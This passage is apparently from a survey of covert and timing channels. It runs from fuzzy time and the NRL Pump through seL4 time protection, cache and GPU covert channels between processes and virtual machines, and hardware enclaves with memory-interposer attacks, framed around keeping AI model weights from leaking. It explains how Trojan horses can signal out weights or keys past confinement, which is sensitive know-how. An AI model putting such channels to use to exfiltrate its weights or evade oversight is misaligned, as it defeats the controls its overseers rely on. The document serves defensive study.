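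However, Hu's figure came from an experiment. Gray learned from Hu and his colleague John Wray that the team had written a sending program and a receiving program and timed them on the real system. The channel can therefore carry at least that much, but a better-designed pair of programs might send more.

Gray tried to calculate the channel's exact capacity and failed. What the receiver sees on one tick depends on when the last tick came, so an analyst has to consider whole sequences of signals rather than one signal at a time. If the sender can choose between flooding the bus and staying off it in each millisecond, there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible sequences in a tenth of a second, and the analyst has to find the best way of choosing among them. In *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, Gray (1993) instead made more pessimistic assumptions about the spies' surroundings,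 which gave an upper bound on the capacity.

Trostle (1993) also gave reason to doubt that the low figure held for the whole system. His model of an operating system with fuzzy time predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second at the VAX kernel's settings, or about one bit per tick. One of his remedies was to redesign the scheduler, so this channel may well not have used the bus. At either 10 or 50 bits per second, a 128-bit key would leak within seconds.

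Gray thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea but listed several other drawbacks that Hu had not discussed at length. Programs that control machinery need an accurate clock and may be unable to run under fuzzy time. Each disk request waits for a tick before it is sent, and the reply waits for another before it is delivered. A database could therefore become noticeably slower to respond even if the processor does nearly as much work overall, though nobody had measured this slowdown.

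Fuzzy time also has to slow down communication that the security policy allows. If a high process could read a low process's memory directly, the low process could use that memory to signal each of its ticks, and the two would be synchronized again. The designers therefore planned to blur the timing of such reads too.

The kernel needed more than 1,400 random bits a second for each fuzzy clock. The designers accepted a lower-quality random number generator to get them fast enough. A spy who could predict its output, or reconstruct it later, could undo much of the blurring.

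Digital had already cancelled the VAX kernel when Hu presented his work, so fuzzy time was never tested in general use. The idea came back with cloud computing, where customers who don't trust one another share hardware. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen (Short Paper)*, applied it to Xen, a program that runs many virtual machines on one computer. Until then it was unclear whether fuzzy time could work on the x86 processors that most such computers use, because they let programs read a counter that advances with every processor cycle.

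Even without that counter, a program with two threads can make a clock by having one of them do nothing but count. A hostile web page can also make a clock, for instance by playing a video with a subtitle for every millisecond and checking which subtitle is showing. A designer who relies on fuzzy time has to find every such clock, which is easier than finding every channel but is the same kind of task.

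### Partitioning at random

Gray's own proposal, *probabilistic partitioning*, combines noise with partitioning. Every 10 milliseconds, the hardware generates a random bit that puts the bus in either insecure or secure mode until the next bit. In insecure mode, the processors compete for the bus as usual. In secure mode, each processor gets a fixed slot in turn, which goes unused if that processor doesn't need it. No information can leak through the bus in secure mode, because no processor's traffic affects another's.

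Unlike fuzzy time, this is easy to analyse because each 10-millisecond interval is independent of the last, so the standard formula for a noisy channel applies. The table gives the capacity for a machine with four processors, using Gray's assumption that the spies could distinguish 100 levels of bus traffic. The last column shows the largest average share of the bus that one processor can get when the other three are idle.

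| Time in insecure mode | Capacity in bits per second | Largest share for one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 664 | 100% |
| 50% | 331 | 63% |
| 15% | 99 | 36% |
| 1.5% | 10 | 26% |
| 0% | 0 | 25% |

The channel's capacity and a busy processor's share of the bus both fall almost linearly as the bus spends more time in secure mode. Gray considered this precise trade-off the main advantage of his method. Reducing the capacity to the 10 bits per second that Hu reported would require keeping the bus in secure mode 98.5% of the time. A busy processor would then get 26% of the bus, compared with 25% if there were no leak. An owner who needs a rate that low may as well partition the bus completely.

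Probabilistic partitioning lets programs keep an accurate clock that ticks every 10 milliseconds, and it needs only 100 random bits a second. It works even if the spies are perfectly synchronised. But it requires special hardware, which Hu had avoided, and it closes only the bus channel.

That last limitation applies to partitioning in general. A partition can reduce a leak to zero, but only for the resource that the designer has divided, so the designer again faces Lampson's problem of listing everything that programs share. Fuzzy time weakens every timing channel that relies on the blurred clocks, including undiscovered ones, but it leaves a leak of uncertain size. It also helps less against a receiver that relies on the order of events, as in the disk-arm channel, unless the kernel hides the order too.

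### Acknowledgements and the Pump

The Bell–LaPadula rules let information flow from low to high, but sending files from a low computer to a high one can still leak data because reliable communication goes both ways. The sender keeps each message until the receiver acknowledges it, and sends it again if no acknowledgement arrives. These acknowledgements flow from high to low. Even if they all look the same, a Trojan horse on the high side can encode data in their timing.

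Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, considered two ways to do without acknowledgements. In *read-down*, the low process leaves a message in its own memory and the high process collects it. The low process never learns whether this has happened, so it has to guess when it can safely delete the message. The high process can check at agreed intervals, but short intervals waste its time and long ones limit how many messages can get through. In *blind write-up*, the low process writes directly into the high process's memory, with no confirmation that the message arrived. With either method, if the high side crashes, the low side will keep sending messages that the high side doesn't receive.

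An obvious compromise is to put a buffer between the two. The buffer stores each message, acknowledges it at once, and passes it on to the high side when the high side is ready. The low side then normally sees only how fast the buffer works. Kang and Moskowitz showed how a pair of Trojan horses could defeat this:

1. The high Trojan horse stops collecting messages, and the low one keeps sending them until the buffer is full.
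2. The low Trojan horse sends one more message. The buffer can't acknowledge it until there is room.
3. The high Trojan horse makes room by collecting a message, either as soon as it can to send a 0 or after twice that time to send a 1.
4. The low Trojan horse reads the bit from how long the acknowledgement takes. The buffer is now full again, ready for the next bit.

This channel is mathematically the same as the chess channel. If the fastest acknowledgement takes 1 millisecond, the Trojan horses can send up to 1,000 bits per second by using many different delays. A designer could slow the acknowledgements, but to keep the channel below 1 bit per second, every acknowledgement would have to take at least a second. Honest users could then send no more than one message a second.

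The *Pump*, which Kang and Moskowitz developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, keeps the buffer but adds random delays to the acknowledgements. It sets the delays so that their average matches the high side's recent average time to accept a message. The low side therefore slows down when the high side is slow, which keeps the buffer from filling, but it can't measure how long the high side took to accept any particular message. If the Pump averaged over the last 30 messages, a Trojan horse that held one back for an extra 30 milliseconds would shift the average by only 1 millisecond, and the random delays would largely hide the change.

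According to Kang and Moskowitz, the Pump does not change the average wait for an acknowledgement when there are no Trojan horses, since the low side would have had to slow to the high side's pace anyway. They also designed it to survive crashes. If the buffer keeps its contents when the power fails and every message has a number, the Pump can recognise a message it has already received and acknowledge it again.

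They called the result "quasi-secure" because some information still gets through. A Trojan horse can move the average by changing its pace for long enough, and the Pump has to use the average to match the two sides' speeds. The owner also has to trust the Pump, which handles high data and sends signals to the low side.

A *data diode* avoids the problem by making the return path physically impossible. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. This implements blind write-up in hardware, so no Trojan horse can send anything back through it. But the sender can't find out whether a message has arrived. It can make losses less likely by sending everything several times, adding error-correcting data and keeping to a speed that the receiver should be able to handle, but anything sent while the receiver is switched off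 is still lost.

Both devices are meant to bring data into a protected place. A diode could deliver software updates to a weight enclave without opening a way out. It could not connect the enclave to the public, because the model's answers have to leave.

### Time protection in seL4

The developers of seL4, a very small operating-system kernel, have made the most thorough attempt to remove timing channels by partitioning. In 2013 they published a mathematical proof that seL4 enforces rules on information flow, which covered storage channels but not timing channels.

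Many of the remaining timing channels went through *caches*, small fast memories where a processor keeps copies of recently used data. The receiver fills a cache with its own data and waits. When the sender runs, its data pushes out some of the receiver's. The receiver then reads its own data again, and the slow reads show which parts of the cache the sender used.

In 2014, David Cock and colleagues measured how well several defences worked on seL4, using 2,000 hours of observations on a range of processors. One defence was *cache colouring*. Where data can go in a large cache depends on its memory address, so the kernel can give two programs addresses that never compete for the same part of the cache. Another defence was to end each program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so that a slow cache would not change how far the program got. These defences were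 highly effective on processors a few generations old but weaker on newer ones. For example, the newer processors did not stop a program at exactly the right instruction, which opened new channels.

The researchers responded with a more complete design called *time protection*, which Qian Ge and colleagues published in final form in 2019. They argued that an operating system should stop programs from affecting one another's timing as a matter of course, just as it stops them from writing to one another's memory. The design divides programs into *domains* that must not communicate, and handles each kind of shared state separately.

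| What the domains share | What the kernel does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large caches | Divides them by colouring | Emptying them at every switch would be too slow |
| Small caches and other state inside a processor core | Resets them whenever it switches domains | Colouring can't divide them |
| The kernel's own code and data | Gives each domain its own copy of almost everything | A receiver could otherwise detect which kernel functions the sender had used |
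| The time a switch takes | Waits until a fixed time has passed | Resetting a cache takes longer if the sender has changed more data |
| Signals from devices | Admits only those that belong to the running domain | The sender could arrange for a device to interrupt the receiver |

The fixed switching time is a modern form of Lampson's enforcement rule. It must be at least as long as the slowest possible switch, or the channel reopens.

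Ge and colleagues tested the design on Arm and Intel processors. It reduced most of the channels they measured to a level they could not distinguish from noise, and it slowed ordinary programs only slightly. On the Intel processor, a weak leak remained in one of the caches. The leak shrank when they switched off the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need, and this suggests that the prefetcher retained some information about the sender. Software can reset only the parts of a processor that the manufacturer provides a way to reset, and the Intel processor had no simple way to empty all the small caches. The kernel had to push out the old contents by loading other data, which relies on assumptions about how the cache works.

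The design also leaves a channel open on machines with several cores. Ordinary processors offer no way to partition the bus, so two domains running at the same time on different cores can signal through it. To confine a Trojan horse, the kernel must let only one domain run at a time across all the cores, as Gligor proposed in 1993, with the same risk of leaving processors idle.

Channels inside a processor core are easier to close in hardware than in software. In 2021 Nils Wistoff and colleagues worked with an open-source processor whose design they could change. They found that software alone could not completely reset the core's hidden state, and that trying to do so was very slow. Adding a single instruction to reset that state closed all five channels they tested and required negligible extra hardware. In 2024 Wistoff and colleagues extended the approach from that simple core to a more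 complex one, which reorders instructions to run faster, and reported a slowdown of 1.0%. Anyone who has to use commercial processors still depends on the manufacturer to provide such an instruction.

Proving time protection is harder than the earlier proofs about seL4 because it requires a description of the hardware that includes everything that can affect timing. In 2023, Robert Sison and colleagues showed that such proofs are feasible with a machine-checked proof for a general model of an operating system, though it did not cover seL4's own code. Their proof doesn't need to predict exact times, because a domain's timing can't depend on what other domains did if every piece of hardware state that could influence that timing is either partitioned or reset. Like Millen's proof in the 1970s, it covers only what the model includes, so an undocumented processor component could still provide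 a channel.

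## Timing channels in shared processors and GPUs

Researchers who study rented servers also often examine the cache channel that seL4's developers worked to close. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer. If two virtual machines can signal through the processor, a Trojan horse in one can pass data to a spy in the other, even if no network connects them.

### How a cache carries a bit

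A cache holds data in small blocks called *lines*, and a line's address determines which *set* of places in the cache it can occupy. Each set has room for only a few lines. In an eight-way cache, for example, a set holds eight, and loading a ninth pushes one of them out. As in the seL4 channels, the receiver fills part of the cache and later times itself reading the same data again. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (Han and Talbot, 2026) describes how to send a bit this way through a single set. To send a 1, the sender reads its own data into the set, which pushes out the receiver's lines and makes the second reading slow. To send a 0, the sender does nothing, and the second reading is fast.

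Two programs that share a cache can communicate through timing without accessing each other's data, so access rules don't block this channel. It resembles the one that Bob Mullen demonstrated with page faults, but a cache responds in nanoseconds, while Mullen's disk took milliseconds.

A sender can also use many parts of the cache at once. *Whispers in the Hyper-space*, a 2012 paper on cloud servers by Wu, Xu and Wang, describes an early channel of this kind by Colin Percival, which divided a cache into 32 regions. It carried up to hundreds of kilobytes per second between two programs running at the same time on the same processor core. That is more than ten thousand times the Orange Book's upper threshold of 100 bits per second.

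### Between virtual machines

At first the technique worked much less well in the cloud. In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues sent data through a cache between two virtual machines on EC2, Amazon's cloud service, at 0.2 bits per second. Xu and colleagues later reached 3.20 bits per second, with 9.28% of bits wrong. Wu and colleagues calculated that channel's capacity, after allowing for the errors, as 1.77 bits per second. A 128-bit key leaks in under 11 minutes even at 0.2 bits per second, although Wu and colleagues reported a widespread belief that such slow channels could do very little harm.

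Wu and colleagues gave three reasons for the low rates. First, virtualization hides the physical addresses that determine where data go in the larger caches, so the programs could use only two separate regions instead of 32. Second, the sender and receiver had to take strict turns on the processor, and any other virtual machine that ran between them could destroy the signal. In Xu's laboratory tests, adding one moderately busy virtual machine raised the error rate from about 1% to between 20% and 30%. On EC2, only 10.5% of the receiver's measurements were usable. Third, two programs on different processors might not share a cache.

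Wu and colleagues avoided these problems by running the sender and receiver at the same time and using the memory bus instead of a cache. The sender transmits a 1 by running *atomic* instructions, which a processor must complete without interference from other processors. On the x86 processors they tested, these instructions could slow memory access throughout the machine. The receiver detects the slowdown by timing its own memory accesses and averaging the times over a fixed period.

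This channel is a modern version of the bus channel that Digital Equipment found in the VAX security kernel. In the laboratory it carried more than 700 bits per second with very few errors, while the VAX channel carried at least 1,000. On EC2 it carried more than 100 bits per second, just above the Orange Book's upper threshold.

The 2009 team also tried the memory bus on EC2 and measured 0.006 bits per second, but they didn't try to optimize the channel. Three years later the rate was more than 16,000 times higher, probably more because of better technique than faster hardware. A low rate from a first attempt is therefore weak evidence that a channel is safe.

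In 2015 Fangfei Liu and colleagues showed that attacks through the *last-level cache* were practical. All the cores of a processor typically share this cache, so the two programs don't have to take turns on one core. The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017) reports that Clémentine Maurice and colleagues found a way to handle errors and schedule the communication between two virtual machines, and published working code. Their result contradicted the assumption that noise from other customers would make cache channels useless in practice.

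### Two programs on one GPU

Large AI models run mostly on *graphics processing units* (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. A single program often leaves part of a GPU idle, so NVIDIA, the largest manufacturer, offers ways for several programs to share one. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) compares two of them. Multi-Process Service (MPS) divides the computing resources among programs, but the programs still share the caches and memory control. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both the computing and memory resources into partitions.

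Han and Talbot built their channels between two processes under MPS. An NVIDIA data-centre GPU contains roughly a hundred *streaming multiprocessors*, each of which runs many threads in groups of 32. One load instruction can fetch a different value for each thread in a group, so it may need data from up to 32 cache lines. Before the multiprocessor reads a line from its cache, it must check the line's *tag*, a label showing which part of memory the line came from.

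Han and Talbot timed loads from chosen addresses and worked out that each multiprocessor has four units for looking up tags. The address of a line determines which unit checks it, and each unit checks one line per clock cycle. A load of 32 lines therefore takes 8 cycles if the lines are spread evenly over the four units, and 32 cycles if they all go to the same unit. The multiprocessor looks up tags for only one load at a time, so no other load can use the remaining three units in the meantime.

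The sender sends a 1 by issuing a stream of loads that each put all 32 lines into one unit, and a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver repeatedly times a simple load, which takes longer when the sender is holding up the lookups. Both processes use the same GPU clock to divide time into slots of a few microseconds, with one bit in each slot. The receiver averages its timings in each slot and records a 1 if the average is above the median for the whole message. The processes need no acknowledgements because they share an accurate clock, which fuzzy time was meant to prevent.

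This channel reached 20.0 megabits per second on the V100, 27.0 on the A100 and 44.0 on the H100, with fewer than 1% of bits wrong. The H100's rate is 440,000 times the Orange Book's upper threshold. A similar channel through the *banks*, the parts of the cache that hold the data, reached 11.4, 18.0 and 29.3 megabits per second on the same three GPUs.

These figures are totals for a sender and a receiver on every multiprocessor, an extreme case of the parallel aggregation that Shieh described. Han and Talbot attribute the rise to newer GPUs having more multiprocessors and to each multiprocessor being able to work with shorter time slots. The V100 has 80 multiprocessors, the A100 has 108 and the H100 has 132. Dividing the tag-lookup rates by these numbers gives about 250 kilobits per second per multiprocessor on the V100 and A100, and 333 on the H100. The A100 was therefore faster than the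 V100 on this channel only because it has more multiprocessors, while the H100 also gained from shorter time slots. Manufacturers add multiprocessors to speed up legitimate work, so the bandwidth of this kind of channel is likely to keep growing unless they change the design.

Both channels are inside a multiprocessor, so an owner can remove them by using MIG, which gives each customer separate multiprocessors.

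### Across MIG partitions

MIG partitions still share the GPU's connection to the rest of the computer, and in 2023 researchers found that they also shared a cache of address translations. *Veiled Pathways* describes further channels between partitions, in parts of the GPU outside the multiprocessors. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues found a side channel that works despite MIG's division of the cache. It uses memory barriers, which are instructions that control the order of memory operations.

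Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that all MIG partitions also share hardware counters in NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. The GPU can read directly from the processor's memory, and the counters track how often it reads each region. After 256 reads, the *driver*, the software that controls the GPU, moves the data to the GPU's own faster memory. There are only 256 counters, arranged in eight sets of 32.

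The counters can carry a bit much as a cache does. The receiver reads one of its pages almost 256 times and pauses. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own regions to take over the whole set of counters, which erases the receiver's count. The receiver then makes its last few reads. The bit is a 0 if the page moves to the GPU's memory and a 1 if it stays where it was. An ordinary program can't see which counters its data will use, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that a single 512-megabyte block of memory covers all eight sets.

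This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% of the bits wrong. Using two sets at once raised the rate to 15,500 and the errors to about 5%. Another channel used delays in the driver, which the partitions also share. It reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors but worked in only about half of the runs.

NVIDIA acknowledged the researchers' findings but said it did not consider them a security issue. It described the side-channel leakage as coarse-grained and said that customers who don't trust each other do not share *NVLink*, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues replied that their attack doesn't require the sender and receiver to share NVLink. Even if side-channel leakage is coarse-grained, a covert channel could still be a security issue because its sender cooperates.

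### Between separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the channels inside it, but the GPUs in one server still share connections and memory. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) demonstrated a covert channel between two V100s by sending the text "Hello,NVLink!" through congestion on their NVLink connection.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of such a channel. The receiver repeatedly copies 256 bytes from the other GPU and times each copy. The sender signals a 1 by copying data over the same connection at the same time, and a 0 by waiting. On V100s in Google's cloud, the channel carried 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% errors. On P100s in an NVIDIA server, it carried 60.71 kilobits per second with 1.86% errors.

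Both programs ran inside a single virtual machine, and the tests covered only the first two generations of NVLink. Zhang and colleagues could not create the contention between virtual machines that the covert channel needs. They still found a side channel between virtual machines, because performance counters on the GPU revealed the other machine's traffic.

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that two GPUs can also signal without NVLink, through the server's main memory. The receiver's GPU measures how long it takes to read from its own buffer in that memory. The sender's GPU transmits a 1 by writing to many pages of the memory, and a 0 by staying idle. The sender spreads its writes over many pages because the server has to translate each page's address, and looking up the translations adds traffic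 to the *memory controller*, the circuit that handles access to the memory.

At 20 bits per second, a 512-bit message arrived without errors, and three shorter messages had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, the error rate was about 9%. The receiver could make only about 340 measurements a second while the sender was busy, or three or four per bit at that rate. If the errors were independent flips, the formula for Millen's bit-flipping machine would give a capacity of about 56 bits per second.

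The channel works only if both GPUs use the same memory controller. The sender delayed the receiver's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they did not. Servers with two processors usually have separate controllers for each, so the server's owner can nearly eliminate the channel by placing customers on separate controllers.

The table shows how long some of these channels would take to move a terabyte, ignoring errors.

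| What the two programs share | Where | Bits per second | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-lookup units | One H100 under MPS | 44,000,000 | 2 days |
| NVLink | Two V100s in one virtual machine | 70,590 | 3.6 years |
| Counters for reads from main memory | Two MIG partitions of a GH200 | 8,500 | 30 years |
| Memory bus | Two virtual machines on EC2 | Just over 100 | About 2,500 years |
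| Memory controller | Two separate GPUs in a server | 20 | 12,700 years |

Only the channel within a single GPU is fast enough to leak a whole large model in a practical amount of time, but even the slowest channel in the table would leak a 128-bit key in 6.4 seconds.

### Leaks from honest programs

The same components can reveal what an honest program is doing. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the driver delays on the GH200 to identify which of 20 language models was running in another partition, with up to 94% accuracy. Song and colleagues estimated the length of a model's answers from another GPU. In about two thirds of attempts, the receiver could tell one request from the next, and the estimates then closely matched the true lengths. The method required a model that continually wrote data to the server's main memory. The signal disappeared when they tested widely used serving software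 that wrote there only in short bursts.

Neither experiment recovered any of a model's weights. The more serious danger is a leak of the key to an encrypted copy of the weights. Han and Talbot recovered a complete 128-bit key from an H100 by timing a million encryptions, but they took the timings directly on the GPU under clean conditions, and the encryption program used table lookups that depended on the key. A program that avoids such lookups would not leak the key this way.

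### What a spy would still need

The covert-channel experiments all began with the sender and receiver already running on the same machine, which may be hard for a spy to arrange. Semal and colleagues scored published channels between virtual machines by how practical they would be to deploy, and cache channels scored lowest.

But getting the programs onto the same machine is not always difficult. In the 2009 experiments on EC2, the researchers waited for a target virtual machine to start and then launched 20 of their own. About 40% of the time, one of them landed on the same computer as the target. Inside an AI company, the programs might end up on the same machine without any effort by the spy if the company runs other jobs on the servers that hold its weights.

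The sender also has to be able to read the weights. A Trojan horse in the software that runs the model can do this, but one in an unrelated job on the same GPU normally can't. A sender that used every multiprocessor at full speed would also slow down the model, which might alert the operators. None of the rates in the table was measured while the sender had to stay hidden and a large model was serving users.

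A covert channel between programs on a shared processor only moves data within the building, so the receiving program still has to send the data out. The slowest part of the route determines how long the theft takes. A spy could move a terabyte between two programs on an H100 in two days, but sending it out over a 1-megabit-per-second connection would take about three months. A fast covert channel is most useful to a spy when the program with the weights has no outside connection and a neighbouring program has a fast one.

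### One tenant per machine

Every channel in this section depends on hardware that the sender and receiver share. If a computer runs only one customer's programs, a Trojan horse in one of them can't use that hardware to signal to anyone else's program. This separation also blocks undiscovered channels of this kind, so the owner doesn't need a list of the shared components. Proctor and Neumann's argument led to the same remedy, with a separate computer for each security level.

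Amazon was already selling this kind of separation in 2012. Wu and colleagues thought it effectively eliminated the channels through shared hardware, but it was expensive for small customers. Each virtual machine cost 23.5% more, and Amazon added a flat charge of $10 an hour, so 20 small virtual machines cost about seven times the usual price. A customer with thousands of machines would pay little more than the extra 23.5%.

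A company that trains large models can usually fill whole servers with its own work, so excluding other customers should cost it little. But one of the company's own jobs can also act as the receiver. If an employee's experiment with internet access runs beside the model, a Trojan horse in the model's software can signal to it just as it would to a stranger's program. The company therefore has to limit the machines that hold the weights to programs that need to read them, and run jobs with looser network access elsewhere. A Trojan horse on a machine with the weights would then have to send data out through that machine's own connections, where the company can monitor and limit the traffic.

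## What hardware enclaves hide and what they let out

Whoever runs a server can normally read its contents, even if no other customers share it. The operating system can normally read every program's memory, and on a rented machine so can the *hypervisor*, the cloud company's software that runs the virtual machines. Chip makers designed hardware enclaves to stop both from reading a program's memory.

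### How an enclave receives a secret

In Intel's *Software Guard Extensions* (SGX), an enclave is a region of one program's memory. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, explain the mechanism. A company could use it to run a model on somebody else's computer as follows:

1. The operating system loads the program into the enclave, and the processor computes a *measurement*, which is a cryptographic hash of the starting code and data. Any change to the program would change the measurement.
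2. The processor blocks all outside software from reading or altering the enclave's memory. Data are unencrypted only inside the chip, and the processor encrypts them whenever they move out to the main memory.
3. The processor produces an *attestation*, a statement of the measurement signed with a key that only a genuine chip should have.
4. The company checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved. If they match, it sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
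5. The program decrypts the weights and starts to answer queries.

The operating system still controls when the program runs and where its memory goes, so it can stop the program at any time, but it can read the program's data only in encrypted form.

Newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can run ordinary software with few changes. Intel's version is *Trust Domain Extensions* (TDX). AMD built its version in stages, which Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists. SEV encrypted a virtual machine's memory, SEV-ES also protected the contents of its registers, and SEV-SNP stopped the hypervisor from altering that memory or replacing it with an old copy. NVIDIA's *confidential computing* extends the protection to GPUs. The virtual machine checks an attestation from the GPU before exchanging encrypted data with it.

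### Shielding and confining

An enclave's user trusts the program and distrusts the supervisor, the reverse of the customer in Lampson's confinement problem. Hunt and colleagues point out that enclaves are meant for applications that do not collude with the machine's owner, so an enclave protects a program from the owner but does not confine it.

Attestation does not change this, because a measurement proves which program is running, not that the program is harmless. If the company approved a program that already contained a Trojan horse, the measurement will match and the company will send it the key. Code in an SGX enclave can also write to ordinary memory outside the enclave, where the host can read it, so the simplest way to leak the weights is to copy them there. The enclave may also help the Trojan horse by preventing an honest operator from seeing what the program is doing.

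Blocking direct copying still leaves subtler channels. A program in an enclave has to ask the operating system for files and network connections, and it can encode data in the number and size of its requests. The operating system also handles the enclave's page faults, so it can see which pages the program uses. This is Bob Mullen's page-fault channel, except that the receiver is now the operating system and doesn't need to time anything. Encrypting memory also doesn't stop programs from slowing each other down, so contention channels such as the one Song and colleagues found between separate GPUs would probably still work.

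### A sandbox inside an enclave

Hunt and colleagues built Ryoan to both shield a program and confine it. A user sends private data, such as tax documents or genetic test results, to a company that runs its own software on computers it owns or rents. The user trusts neither the software nor the computers, which may work together to leak the data. Ryoan puts a trusted *sandbox*, a program that restricts another program, inside each enclave, and the sandbox loads the company's software. The user checks the sandbox's measurement and doesn't have to inspect the company's code.

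Before the software runs, the sandbox verifies that its instructions cannot reach memory outside their own region or call the operating system directly. Once the software has received the user's data, four further rules apply:

- It can make no calls to the operating system. Any files it needs must already be in memory, and its temporary files exist only inside the enclave.
- The sandbox reads the whole input before the software starts, so the pattern of reading reveals nothing.
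- The length of the output depends only on the length of the input, by a formula fixed in advance. The sandbox pads an output that is too short and cuts off one that is too long.
- After each request, the sandbox returns the software to its state before it saw the data.

These rules closely follow Lampson's. The last one makes the software memoryless, and the fixed output length is a case of masking. Ryoan also applies transitivity by requiring any other company's software that receives the data to run in a sandbox too.

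The host can still measure how long the software takes to process a request. Hunt and colleagues proposed fixing the processing time before the software receives any data, with the sandbox idling until that time is up. This would close the channel, but every request would take as long as the slowest, and they left building it to future work. Their prototype only limits the software to one timing signal per request. Hunt and colleagues also describe a compromise with less idling, which allows a few set durations. With eight durations, the software can leak three bits per request.

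Three bits is a tight limit if the software sees each secret only once, as in Ryoan. But a model uses its weights for every request, so a spy who could send requests and time the processing could ask for a different part of the secret each time. At three bits per request, leaking a 128-bit key would take 43 requests, and leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 2.7 trillion.

Hunt and colleagues tested Ryoan on four tasks, using a laptop with an early SGX processor. The processor lacked some features that Ryoan needs, so they inserted delays to simulate part of the slowdown.

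| Task | Input | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| Spam and virus filtering | 250 emails | 48% |
| Translation from French | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |
| Predicting disease from genes | 20,000 records | 419% |

The gene task slowed down the most because each record needs only about a millisecond of computing, compared with about two seconds for an image, so the fixed time spent padding the data and resetting the software dominates. To reset the software, the sandbox saves a copy of it once loaded and restores only the memory pages that have changed, which takes under 10 milliseconds. Reloading the software each time would take far longer. The virus scanner, for example, needs 24 seconds to load its database but about an eighth of a second to check an email.

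A large language model also computes for a long time on each request, so its slowdown might be closer to that of the image task. But Ryoan gives each program only 4 gigabytes of address space, far too little for a large language model, and the measured slowdowns do not include fixed processing times. Chatbot answers also vary widely in length, so padding them all to match the longest would add a lot of overhead.

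Using Ryoan for weights presents a more basic difficulty. Ryoan protects a user's secret and returns the result to the same user, so the sandbox doesn't need to examine the result's contents. With weights, the secret belongs to the company and the result goes to a member of the public, who may be the spy. Hunt and colleagues do consider a company that wants to hide its methods from users. In their example, the genetic testing firm 23andMe sends data to Amazon's software for analysis, and a second 23andMe program checks that the result doesn't reveal the firm's methods before releasing it. Ryoan ensures that the result passes through this program, but 23andMe has to write the check. An AI company would need a program that could recognise weights hidden in an ordinary answer.

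### What the manufacturers exclude

Ryoan also does not address any hardware channels, including caches, page faults and performance counters. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that each of these defeats Ryoan's purpose and hoped others would fix them.

AMD excludes many of the same channels from what SEV-SNP promises. Singh's slides list protection against only "certain" side channels. Researchers have since shown that a hostile hypervisor can learn about a virtual machine by tracing its activity or by using the processor's features for dividing the cache. AMD classes these techniques as outside its threat model in two security bulletins, *SNPeek* and *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*. In *TDXRay*, AMD took the same view of a tool that traces which pages and cache lines an Intel TDX machine uses.

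AMD advises programmers to use *constant-time* algorithms, which take the same time whatever the secret is. This helps against accidental leaks but not against a Trojan horse, whose author wants the timing to depend on the secret. Features that reduce what the host can observe would help against both, and AMD has added some to its Zen 5 processors.

Physical attacks are the other main exclusion. According to Singh, SEV-SNP covers "offline" attacks, such as a *cold-boot* attack, in which a thief switches a machine off and reads what remains in its memory chips. It does not cover tampering with the memory while the machine is running. Intel states that the memory encryption in its server processors gives limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues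 report that commercial threat models for AI accelerators, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, also exclude physical attacks.

The manufacturers are fairly open about these limits. AMD (2020) warned at the start of its SEV-SNP white paper that readers should take each description as a "goal" and not a guarantee. Customers may still expect more, because they usually rent an enclave to avoid trusting the people who run the machine, and those people have physical access to the hardware.

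### Reading encrypted memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, and a break of AMD's SEV |
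| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | Under $1,000 | Intel keys for SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these attacks are possible because the encryption is *deterministic*, meaning that writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues attribute the change to Intel's wish to protect up to a terabyte of memory on servers, compared with 512 megabytes before.

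WireTap and TEE.fail only listen to the memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues describe how TEE.fail recovers a signing key:

1. The attacker changes the operating system so that the data of interest go to the memory module with the interposer, and forces them out of the processor's caches.
2. To sign a message, the program calculates a table of values from a public number. The attacker can calculate the same values, and so builds a dictionary of what each one looks like when encrypted.
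3. The program then works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which value it takes from the table.
4. The attacker sees the encrypted value on its way to the processor, finds it in the dictionary, and so learns those bits. With the whole secret number and the finished signature, the attacker can calculate the signing key.

Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from a signing program on AMD's processor without breaking the encryption, even though the program used constant-time code. AMD had warned in 2022 that someone watching the memory bus might deduce data in this way.

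Battering RAM interferes with the traffic instead. Its interposer maps two addresses to the same memory location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not protect.

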